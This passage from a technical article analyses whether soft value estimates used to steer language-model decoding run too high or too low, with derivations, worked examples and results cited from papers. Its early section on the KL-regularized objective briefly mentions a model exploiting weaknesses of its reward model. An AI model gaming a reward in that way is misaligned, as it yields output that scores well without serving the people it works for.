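# Overestimation bias in soft value estimates used to steer language models

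## How does a value estimate steer a language model?

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is roughly a word or part of a word. A value estimate is a numerical prediction of how good an unfinished text will be once it is complete. Some methods use these estimates to steer the model by raising the probability of tokens that lead to high estimates and lowering the probability of the others at each step, often without changing the model's weights. Overestimation bias is the tendency of these estimates to be too high on average.

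The forecast quantity is often a "soft value", which gives more weight to the best continuations of a text than to the rest. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Soft Q(λ)*, trace the idea to work on control problems by Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov in 2005 and 2006. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a framework for training models to reason, starts from the same objective and soft value.

### Text generation as a series of choices

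Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added.

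*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which a reward scores the complete response and every unfinished text gets zero. For a mathematics problem, the reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a chat response, it is usually the output of a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons between responses. That output is a proxy for quality and can be wrong.

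### The objective and its solution

The obvious plan is to change the model so that its average reward is as high as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain what goes wrong: the model can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of getting better. So the standard objective charges for the drift. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model (the language model before steering), $\pi$ for any steered version, $y$ for a complete response to a fixed prompt and $r(y)$ for its reward. The aim is then

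$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The temperature $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the reference model, so a small $\beta$ means strong steering.

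This problem has an exact solution, and the proof is short enough to give. Define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

The normaliser $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective cancels the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms and leaves $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy, and $\beta\log Z$ is the highest achievable score, including the penalty. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives the proof in this form and calls the result classical.

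The best steered model reweights the reference model's probabilities. If one response's reward is $\beta$ higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

### From whole responses to single tokens

The solution assigns probabilities to complete responses, but a model has to pick tokens one at a time. The soft value connects the two. For a partial text $s$, it is

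$$V^*(s) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the ways the reference model might finish $s$. For a finished text the soft value is just the reward. For the bare prompt it is $\beta\log Z$.

Now sort the continuations of $s$ by their first token $a$. The average over all of them is the average over each group, weighted by how likely the reference model is to start that way. This gives a recursion:

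$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{V^*(s+a)/\beta}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted log-sum-exp, a smooth relative of the maximum. Under $\pi^*$, the total probability of all responses that begin with $s$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,e^{V^*(s)/\beta}/Z$. Dividing this quantity for $s+a$ by the same quantity for $s$ yields the steering rule:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V^*(s+a)-V^*(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

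A token gains probability if it leads to a text with a higher soft value than the current one, and loses probability if it leads to a lower one. When the ratios of new to old probability are multiplied over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) states equivalently that the token-by-token log-ratios add up to $r(y)/\beta - \log Z$. Steering every token by exact soft values therefore reproduces the best response-level model.

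A three-token example illustrates the rule, with numbers from a plot in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). The reference model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. If the text ends right after this token, each token's value is just its reward, which is 0.016 for A, 0.164 for B and 0.820 for C. The least likely token, C, therefore has the highest value.

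With $\beta=0.2$, the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ are 1.08, 2.27 and 60.3. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.81, 0.45 and 3.02, which sum to $Z=4.28$. The soft value of the text before the choice is $0.2\times\log 4.28 = 0.291$. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives steered probabilities of 0.19, 0.11 and 0.70, so steering raises the third token's probability from 0.05 to 0.70.

| β | Soft value before the choice | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
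|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.086 (the mean) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.089 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.291 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| towards 0 | 0.820 (the maximum) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As $\beta$ grows, the soft value falls toward the plain average reward and steering fades. As $\beta$ shrinks, it rises slowly toward the maximum reward. At $\beta=0.05$, the steered model almost always picks C, but the soft value is still 0.15 below C's reward. This gap is $\beta\log(1/0.05)$, the penalty for reaching a token that the unsteered model picks with probability 0.05.

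### Soft value and mean value

The mean value of a partial text is the average reward of the reference model's continuations. It is never above the soft value because of Jensen's inequality.

The average of two numbers' logarithms is never more than the logarithm of their average. The graph of the logarithm flattens as it rises, so a straight line between any two points on it runs below the curve. The height of the line's midpoint is the average of the two logs, and the height of the curve directly above it is the log of the average. The same inequality holds for any number of points with any weights. For 1 and 100, using logs to base ten, the average of the logs is 1, while the log of the average (50.5) is about 1.7.

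The mean value is the average reward $r$, which can be written as the average of $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$. The soft value averages $e^{r/\beta}$ before taking the log, so it is higher unless every continuation has the same reward. Zhang shows that the gap is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)$, which for large $\beta$ is close to the variance of the rewards divided by $2\beta$. A text whose continuations have widely varying rewards therefore has a soft value well above its mean value.

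The soft value can exceed the mean value without being an exaggeration, because the two measure different things. The mean value is the expected reward if the reference model finishes the text alone, while the soft value is what a steered model can achieve from that point on, net of the penalty. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two values rank a pair of branches differently. One branch always leads to a reward of 0.1. On the other, the reference model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The safe branch has the higher mean value, 0.1 compared with 0.05. At $\beta=0.1$, however, the soft values are 0.1 for the safe branch and about 0.70 for the risky one, because a model that is still being steered after the branch can find the path to the reward of 1. The soft values are equal at a $\beta$ of roughly 0.73.

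Confusingly, Mudgal and colleagues use the symbol $V^*$ for the mean value and put it into a steering rule of the same shape. (Their strength parameter $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$.) Their rule is the right answer to a narrower problem, in which steering applies to the next token and the reference model writes the rest. Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of guidance on mathematics problems, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as the reference model:

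| Test | Guidance | Correct answers | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | none | 69.1% | – |
| GSM8K | mean value | 77.8% | 6.39 |
| GSM8K | soft value | 78.4% | 2.65 |
| MATH (competition problems) | none | 25.4% | – |
| MATH | mean value | 24.9% | 15.27 |
| MATH | soft value | 27.1% | 7.14 |

Soft-value guidance was only modestly more accurate than mean-value guidance, but it had less than half the divergence. The choice of value may not explain all of the gap in divergence, since the original mean-value methods also train their estimators differently.

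The soft-value formula assumes that the chosen token fully determines the next text. This assumption fails when an agent calls a search engine, because the model doesn't control the search results. Zhang shows that the recursion then needs a plain average over what the tool might return. Using the log-average for tool outputs too would treat lucky results as something the model could select. By Jensen's inequality, this would make the value too high or, at best, leave it unchanged.

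### Choosing among K candidates

Best-of-K sampling is a cruder way to steer that needs no values for unfinished text. The reference model writes K complete responses, a reward model scores each one, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the method as widely used.

Best-of-K has no temperature, and its only setting is K. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) criticizes the method because increasing K never makes it converge to a fixed compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model. In the three-token example, best-of-K returns C whenever C appears among the candidates. The probability of this is 19% with K = 4 and 92% with K = 50, and it approaches 100% as K grows.

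Soft best-of-K reintroduces the temperature $\beta$. It draws and scores K candidates as best-of-K does, then picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-K. When $\beta$ is very large, all candidates are about equally likely to be picked, which is the same as not steering. As K grows with $\beta$ fixed, the output distribution approaches $\pi^*$, so in the example with $\beta=0.2$, the probability of token C levels off at 70%.

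For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence from $\pi^*$ with $K$ candidates is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))/K$. This bound is about $0.27/K$ for $\beta=1$ and $37/K$ for $\beta=0.2$. For $\beta=0.05$ the numerator exceeds 120 million, which makes the bound too large to be useful at any practical $K$. Many candidates are needed when the target puts nearly all its weight on a rare response, because that response must be sampled before it can be selected.

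The same selection can be applied to pieces of a response. In the blockwise version that Mudgal and colleagues propose, the reference model writes K short continuations of the text so far, the program keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and the process repeats from there. They report matching the rewards of ordinary best-of-K with up to ten times fewer candidates. However, the selection now relies on forecasts for unfinished text.

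### From exact values to estimates

So far we have treated $V^*$ as known, but outside toy examples it never is. Computing it exactly requires averaging over every possible continuation, a sum that Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call intractable in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. In practice, it is estimated in one of two ways. One is to sample N continuations (rollouts) of the partial text, score them, and take $\beta$ times the log of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over that sample. The other is to train a network to predict the value from the partial text alone. This network can be much smaller than the model it steers. Zhou and colleagues steered a 70-billion-parameter model with a value network of 1 billion parameters.

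Either way an estimate goes into a rule that was derived for exact values. Statisticians describe the quality of an estimate by imagining the estimation repeated many times on the same text:

- Bias is the average estimate minus the true value.
- Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average.
- Mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

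Two estimators can have the same mean squared error but be wrong in different ways. If the true soft value is 0.29, an estimator that always returns 0.39 has a mean squared error of 0.01, all from bias. An estimator that returns 0.19 or 0.39 with equal chance has the same mean squared error, all from variance. Averaging many independent runs brings the second estimator's error close to zero but doesn't reduce the first's.

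If the values that steer a language model are only estimates, are they too high, and does that affect what the model writes? Soft values are hard to estimate without bias because the calculation applies a logarithm or a near-maximum to noisy inputs, so noise that averages to zero in the inputs may not average to zero in the result. Having too few continuations and having wrong scores push the estimate in opposite directions.

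## Is a sampled soft value too high or too low?

It can be either. If the rewards are exact, an estimate from a finite number of rollouts is too low on average. If the scores contain errors, those errors usually push the estimate up, and drawing more rollouts doesn't remove the push. Both effects come from one formula:

$$\hat V_N(s) = \beta\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i/\beta}\right).$$

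Here $r_1,\dots,r_N$ are the scores of $N$ continuations of the partial text $s$, all sampled from the reference model. A continuation with score $r$ has weight $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z$ is the expected weight of a continuation sampled this way, so $V^*=\beta\log Z$.

### Too few rollouts make the estimate too low

The sample's average weight, $\hat Z$, is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, but its logarithm is a biased estimate of $\log Z$. By Jensen's inequality, the expected soft value estimate is at or below $V^*$.

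If a partial text's continuations earn a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and $\beta=1$, the weights are 1 and $e$, their average is 1.859, and $V^*=\log 1.859=0.620$. With one rollout, the log undoes the exponential, so the estimate is that rollout's reward. Its expected value is always the mean reward, which here is 0.5. With two rollouts, the estimate is 0 a quarter of the time (both earn 0), 1 a quarter of the time (both earn 1), and $V^*$ half the time (one of each). The expected estimate is therefore 0.560.

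A Taylor expansion gives the size of the error for any rewards. Near $Z$,

$$\log\hat Z \approx \log Z + \frac{\hat Z-Z}{Z} - \frac{(\hat Z-Z)^2}{2Z^2}.$$

The second term averages to zero. The average of $(\hat Z-Z)^2$ is the variance of one weight divided by $N$. Multiplying through by $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_N]-V^* \approx -\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(e^{r/\beta})}{2NZ^2}.$$

Doubling the number of rollouts roughly halves the shortfall. With two rollouts in the example, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.053, and the exact value is 0.060. The shortfall is an average, so a single estimate can still be above $V^*$, as it is whenever both rollouts earn 1.

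Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, analyse this error for a training method that depends on it. Their method pushes the model's log-probability for each response toward a target that contains $\log Z$. They estimate $\log Z$ once per prompt from 24 reference responses and then freeze it. They call the frozen estimate "downward biased" and prove that

$$0 \le \log Z-\mathbb{E}[\log\hat Z] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2Na^2},$$

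where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weights and $a$ is a number that no weight falls below. The proof uses the same expansion, with the remainder bounded by its worst case. For a bound on the soft value itself, multiply by $\beta$.

The bound guarantees that the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$, but it can be far too loose to show the size of the error. In the paper's experiments, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.2$, so weights run from 1 to 148 and $\sigma^2$ can reach about 5,400. With $N=24$, the worst-case bound on the error in the soft value is then about 23, even though the soft value itself can't exceed 1.

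The approximate formula, which has $Z^2$ where the bound has $a^2$, is more informative. With rewards simplified to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the formula gives a shortfall of about 0.004 if the reference model solves a prompt half the time, which hardly matters. If the model solves the prompt once in twenty attempts, $V^*$ is 0.425 and the exact expected estimate from 24 rollouts is 0.331. In 29% of such sets of 24 rollouts, none is correct and the estimate is 0. The true shortfall is 0.094, but the formula predicts 0.061 because a second-order expansion is inaccurate when a few rare weights are enormous. Using too few rollouts does the most harm when prompts are hard and steering is strong.

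In their analysis, training on the same responses used to compute $\hat Z$ adds a further error, also of order $1/N$, because a response with a high reward raises its own normaliser. Leaving each response out of its own estimate removes that error. The rollouts also have to come from the unmodified reference model. Many generation programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which changes the distribution being averaged over, so more rollouts wouldn't remove the resulting error. Cheng and colleagues turned this truncation off.

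They also varied the number of reference responses while holding the training records and the timing of updates fixed. The model had 1.7 billion parameters, and accuracy is the average over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Reference responses per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 | 42.36% |
| 16 | 44.15% |
| 24 | 44.56% |
| 32 | 45.27% |

The trend is consistent with a harmful downward bias that shrinks as $N$ grows, but it doesn't isolate the bias, because the random scatter of the frozen estimates shrinks too. More reference responses also didn't always help under a fixed budget. With 40 responses per prompt split between estimating $Z$ and training the model, accuracy was higher with 24 reference responses than with 32.

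### Wrong scores usually make it too high

Now suppose every continuation is truly worth 0, so $V^*=0$, but the scorer is wrong by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A reward model typically gives the same text the same score every time, so the randomness here is in which texts it overrates and which it underrates.

These errors average to zero, but they raise the average weight. At $\beta=1$, an error of $+1$ multiplies a weight by 2.72 and an error of $-1$ multiplies it by 0.37, so the average weight is 1.54 instead of 1. With one rollout, the expected estimate is still 0. With two, the estimate is 1 a quarter of the time, $-1$ a quarter of the time, and $\log 1.54 = 0.434$ half the time, so the expected estimate is 0.217. As $N$ grows, the expected estimate approaches 0.434.

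The estimator is the same as in the first example, but the spread has a different source. In the first example, some continuations really were better than others and a steered model could favor them, so the spread was part of the value. In the second, there are no better continuations to favor, so anything the spread adds to the estimate is overestimation.

In the second example, the two-token example, both tokens have equal reference probability and lead to texts of true value 0. A value network's estimate for each text is off by $+1$ or $-1$, independently and with equal probability. The soft value before the choice should be 0, but with $\beta=1$ the value computed from the network's two estimates is 0.217 on average. This calculation has no sampling error of the kind described above, because it includes both tokens with their exact probabilities.

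For a general formula, write the estimated value of option $a$ as its true value plus an error $\varepsilon_a$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma_a^2$, and let $p_a$ be its steered probability. If the score of option $a$ rises by a tiny amount, the soft value rises by $p_a$ times that amount. As the score goes on rising, $p_a$ rises too, at the rate $p_a(1-p_a)/\beta$. An overrated option therefore adds more to the soft value than an equally underrated one subtracts. For small independent errors the net effect is

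$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V]-V^* \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_a p_a(1-p_a)\,\sigma_a^2.$$

In the two-token example this gives 0.25, compared with the exact 0.217.

*Extreme Q-Learning* (Garg, Hejna and colleagues, 2023) proves, without the small-error approximation, that if each option's estimated value is right on average, the expected soft value is at or above the true one. This again follows from Jensen's inequality, but with the opposite sign, because log-sum-exp is concave in the weights and convex in the scores. Finite sampling leaves the average weight unbiased, so concavity biases the soft value downward. Score errors leave the scores unbiased but inflate the weights on average, so convexity biases it upward.

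Lowering $\beta$ can increase or decrease the upward error. It increases the factor $1/(2\beta)$, but it also concentrates the steered probabilities, and $p_a(1-p_a)$ is near zero for an option that is almost certain or almost excluded. In the earlier example, the three tokens have rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the soft value comes out about 0.011 too high at $\beta=0.2$. At $\beta=0.05$ the third token has nearly all the probability, and without close competition between options the upward error practically vanishes.

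The bias also depends on whether the scorer's errors are independent across continuations. If the error is the same for every continuation of a text, the estimate shifts by that amount, and these shifts cause no bias if they average to zero over many texts. Errors cause bias through the curvature of the soft value only when they differ between continuations.

The upward result also holds when the scorer's errors are zero-mean among texts of the same true quality, but it can fail when they are zero-mean only overall. For the text whose continuations earn 0 or 1, a cautious scorer might give every continuation 0.5. Its errors average to zero overall, but it underrates every good continuation and overrates every bad one. The estimate is then 0.5 for any number of rollouts, below the true 0.620. Blurring real differences between continuations makes the soft value too low, while adding spurious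 differences makes it too high, and a trained reward model may do some of each.

### More rollouts never lower the expected estimate

In both examples the expected estimate rises with $N$:

| Rollouts $N$ | True rewards 0 or 1, exact scores ($V^*=0.620$) | True rewards 0, scores wrong by ±1 ($V^*=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.591 | 0.340 |
| 8 | 0.606 | 0.393 |
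| no limit | 0.620 | 0.434 |

This holds for any scores. Draw $N+1$ rollouts and form the $N+1$ smaller samples that each leave one of them out. The average weight of the full sample equals the average of the smaller samples' average weights, since every rollout appears in the same number of them. By Jensen's inequality, the estimate from the full sample is then at least the average of the estimates from the smaller ones. Each smaller sample is an ordinary sample of size $N$, which gives

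$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{N+1}] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat V_N].$$

As the number of samples grows, the estimate approaches $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\text{score}/\beta}]$, the soft value of the scores. If the scores are exact, this limit equals $V^*$, and the estimate rises toward it from below. Independent errors in the scores raise the limit above $V^*$, so the estimate passes $V^*$ as it approaches the limit.

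Now suppose the two examples are combined, so that true rewards are 0 or 1 and each score also carries an independent error of $\pm1$. The true soft value is still 0.620. The estimate averages 0.500 with one rollout, which is too low, and 0.760 with two, which is too high. It approaches 1.054 as the number of rollouts grows. With few rollouts, the downward error from limited sampling partly cancels the upward error from noisy scores, but more sampling removes only the downward error.

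For spreads that are small compared with $\beta$, the crossing point has a simple form. Let the true rewards have variance $\tau^2$ and the independent errors variance $\sigma^2$. Expanding the estimator as before gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_N]-V^* \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\left(\sigma^2-\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{N}\right),$$

which is zero at $N=1+\tau^2/\sigma^2$. If true rewards have a standard deviation five times that of the errors, the estimate is too low on average below 26 rollouts and too high above. An accurate scorer can thus stay on the low side for any number of rollouts that a program would realistically draw. But $N$ can't be set at the crossing point without knowing the error variance, and someone who knew that could correct the estimate directly.

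In all of these examples, a plain average is unbiased for every $N$, and more rollouts only make it more precise. The soft value estimate is biased because the log-sum-exp is curved.

### The maximum in Q-learning

Researchers met the upward error decades before language models, in Q-learning. This method, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, learns an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Each time the learner acts, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new situation $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ toward

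$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is the limit of the log-sum-exp as $\beta$ goes to zero, and it is convex too. When the estimates are noisy, the largest of them tends to be one that noise has lifted.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified "a systematic overestimation of utility values" as a main reason that learners storing their estimates in neural networks often failed. A network can't fit every value exactly, so its estimates contain errors, and taking the maximum of these estimates turns errors that average to zero into a consistent upward bias. The update then passes this bias on to the estimate for the previous situation, where a new maximum can add more. Noise in the rewards has a similar effect, and in *Double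 Q-learning*, van Hasselt used a second set of estimates to try to reduce it.

How large is the bias? Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, work out a lower bound for a small test problem. The learner first goes left or right, and each side then offers several actions. On a given side, all $K$ actions pay random rewards with the same mean and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner tries each action $N$ times, averages the results and passes the largest average back to the first choice. On average, the value it passes back is too high by at least

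$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\pi\log 2}}\cdot\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\log K}}{\sqrt N}.$$

With ten actions, $\sigma=1$, $\gamma=1$ and 100 trials per action, the bias is at least 0.10. Halving the bound takes four times as many trials. Döring and colleagues point out that raising all values equally would not affect the choice. But in their problem, the side with noisier rewards or more actions can look better when it is worse.

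This result is consistent with the first half of the argument, even though the noise in that problem comes entirely from finite sampling and the bias is upward, shrinking with more samples. The difference is in the quantity that enters the convex step. Here each action's value is a plain average of rewards, so it is unbiased, and its sampling noise acts as score error when the maximum is taken.

Soft values estimated from exact rewards enter the next step with a downward bias of their own. Suppose a program estimates the soft value after each token from separate rollouts and then combines the results with a log-sum-exp at the same $\beta$. To second order, an estimate with variance $\sigma_a^2$ is too low by $\sigma_a^2/(2\beta)$. Averaged over the tokens, this lowers the combined value by $\sum_a p_a\sigma_a^2/(2\beta)$, while the convexity of the log-sum-exp raises it by $\sum_a p_a(1-p_a)\sigma_a^2/(2\beta)$.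 Together they leave

$$-\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_a p_a^2\,\sigma_a^2,$$

which is never positive. So exact rewards and consistent soft averaging give a low estimate however many stages the calculation has. A method that takes plain averages first and then a maximum or a log-sum-exp is in the position of Q-learning, and finite sampling can push its result up.

### Softer replacements for the maximum

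If the maximum causes the overestimation, a gentler operation should cause less. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, built an algorithm called G-learning on this idea. They compare the bias to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. G-learning replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp weighted by a simple prior policy, which plays the part of the reference model. (The paper minimises costs and uses $\beta$ for the inverse of the temperature, so its formulas look reversed.)

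At a very high temperature the update averages over the prior's actions, which undervalues the best one. At temperature zero the update is ordinary Q-learning, which overvalues the best action. Since the result changes continuously in between, some temperature makes the update unbiased. Fox and colleagues admit that this argument doesn't identify that temperature. In their experiments they set the temperature after $t$ updates to $1/(kt)$, and they suggest choosing the constant $k$ by trial runs. With this schedule, learning begins close to the prior and becomes greedier as the estimates improve.

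That balance doesn't carry over to language-model steering, where the target is the soft value itself. In G-learning, the target is the value of the best action without any penalty, so the penalty's downward pull is an error that can offset the noise. Take two equally likely options with true values of 1 and 0, again with independent errors of $\pm1$. At a temperature of about 0.39, the expected log-sum-exp is 1.00, which matches the true maximum. But the true soft value at that temperature is 0.76, so the estimate is 0.24 too high. In the two-token example, the true soft value is 0 at every temperature, and the expected estimate is above 0 for any finite $\beta$.

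Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, studied a different replacement for the maximum: an average of the $Q$ values with weights proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$. They prove that, if all actions have the same true value, this average never overestimates more than the maximum does, and that its overestimation grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The average can still overestimate at any finite $\beta$, because errors in the $Q$ values also affect the weights.

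A softmax-weighted mean is not a soft value. The log-sum-exp equals that mean minus the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ for moving away from the reference probabilities, so it is always the lower of the two. The two-token example shows how far apart their upward biases can be:

| $\beta$ | Log-sum-exp | Softmax-weighted mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.381 | 0.500 |
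| 0.2 | 0.431 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Song and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations with normally distributed errors. They also replaced the maximum in a deep Q-learning program with each of the two operators and trained it on six Atari games. The log-sum-exp operator, called "mellowmax", is the soft-value formula with equal reference probabilities. Both operators scored higher on average than the maximum in every game. On Asterix, a standard case of severe overestimation, the mean score was 197 with the maximum, 8,868 with the softmax-weighted mean and 11,204 with mellowmax. On Ms. Pacman, mellowmax scored 2,459 and the maximum 2,369, a difference well within the variation between runs.

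The networks trained with the softmax-weighted mean also produced lower value estimates, as the theory predicts. Lower bias may not be the only reason for their higher scores, because the softer operator also made the training gradients less noisy. Too much softening can reduce scores. When Song and colleagues combined their operator with double Q-learning, the score on Asterix fell from 10,266 at $\beta=0.2$ to 3,477 at $\beta=1$, below the 5,524 they got with the plain maximum.

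### What Extreme Q-Learning bounds

Garg and colleagues go further and learn the soft value directly. They train a network $h$ on sampled values $x$ with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{(x-h)/\beta}-\frac{x-h}{\beta}-1\right],$$

which is smallest at $h=\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{x/\beta}]$. The loss punishes a prediction that is too low much more than one that is too high, so $h$ settles above the mean. With $N$ samples the minimum is the rollout estimator. Garg and colleagues note that its exponential is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, while its log is only consistent, meaning that it converges to the right answer as $N$ grows.

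Their appendix has a section on overestimation bias that is easy to misread. For estimated values $\hat Q$ that are right on average and lie between $-Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$, it states

$$V^* \le \mathbb{E}[\hat V] \le \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]+\beta\log\cosh(Q_{\max}/\beta),$$

where $\mu$ is the reference policy. The left-hand inequality is the upward result for score errors. The right-hand one limits how far the estimate can rise above the *mean* value. The paper calls this distance a bias, but it includes the legitimate difference between the soft value and the mean value. In the first example above that difference is 0.120 with no score error at all. The inequality therefore doesn't isolate how much of an estimate is error.

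The upper bound also needs a correction. Suppose there are two options whose values are exact. The better one is worth 1 and has reference probability 0.1, and the other is worth $-1$. At $\beta=0.1$ the soft value is 0.77, which is above the stated upper bound of 0.13. The proof uses a reverse form of Jensen's inequality and leaves out a factor of 2. Restoring it doubles the $\log\cosh$ term and raises the bound to 1.06. This correction doesn't affect the left-hand inequality, which determines the direction of the bias.

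In the same paper, Garg and colleagues argue that Q-learning's errors should come to follow a skewed distribution called the Gumbel, because Q-learning takes one maximum after another. The largest of many independent random numbers tends toward a Gumbel distribution, much as averages tend toward a normal one. In a simulated running task, a Gumbel curve fit the errors better than a normal curve.

If independent, zero-mean Gumbel errors with scale $\beta$ are added to a set of values $Q(a)$, the expected maximum of the noisy values is exactly $\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)/\beta}$, which is the soft value computed from the true values. The soft value therefore equals an overestimate of the true maximum. Whether it is a good estimate depends on whether the excess over the true maximum represents something a policy can obtain.

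In *Double Gumbel Q-Learning*, Hui, Courville and Bacon dispute the fit. They model the noise as coming from two Gumbel sources, one in the current estimate and one in the target it is trained toward. The difference between the two noise terms follows a symmetric logistic distribution, whose spread they let vary from one situation to another. On a pole-balancing task, this distribution described the errors better than a single Gumbel did. The two groups fitted their curves by different methods, which may partly explain the disagreement.

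For continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, Hui and colleagues approximate the soft value by the mean plus a constant $c$ times the estimated noise level. They call $c$ the pessimism factor. Increasing $c$ raised the average value estimate. With their default of $c = -0.1$, the target is slightly below the mean.

Neither group tested language models. The dispute about the shape of the error distribution matters little when errors are small compared with $\beta$, because the second-order formula uses only the variances. It matters when errors are large. In the two-token example at $\beta=0.2$, the formula predicts an upward bias of 1.25, while the exact bias is 0.431 and cannot exceed 0.5 at any temperature. Normally distributed errors of the same variance would put no ceiling on a single estimate, and the average bias would approach 0.56 at very small $\beta$.

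## Which decoding methods are exposed to the upward bias?

Every method that steers by estimated values is exposed to the upward bias when it chooses a token, because the tokens it favors are more often overrated than underrated. Fewer methods are exposed earlier, when they compute the values, because the bias enters then only if the method applies an exponential, a log-sum-exp or a maximum to scores that contain errors. Several well-known methods use none of these in training. Their papers rarely give the sign of the error, but it follows from what each value network learns to predict.

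Choosing tokens by their estimated values is enough to make the chosen token's estimate too high on average. In the two-token example, steering at $\beta=1$ gives more probability to whichever token has the higher estimate, so the chosen token's estimate averages 0.381 although both tokens are worth 0. For small errors, this excess is about $\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p_a(1-p_a)\sigma_a^2$, twice the bias of the log-sum-exp. The excess doesn't affect the value network if the method discards the estimate after choosing.

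### Mean values under the reference model

Controlled Decoding trains a network $V_\theta$ to predict the reward from a partial text. Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. In the first, CD-FUDGE, which adapts an earlier method by Yang and Klein, the reference model writes a complete response and the reward model scores it. Training then moves the prediction for every partial text along the way toward that one score, by minimizing

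$$\tfrac12\sum_t\big(V_\theta(y_{\le t})-r(y)\big)^2.$$

A single response is a noisy guide to how a partial text usually turns out, but predicting the average of the targets minimizes the average squared error, so with enough data the network learns that average. Reward errors also cancel out if they average to zero over a text's continuations.

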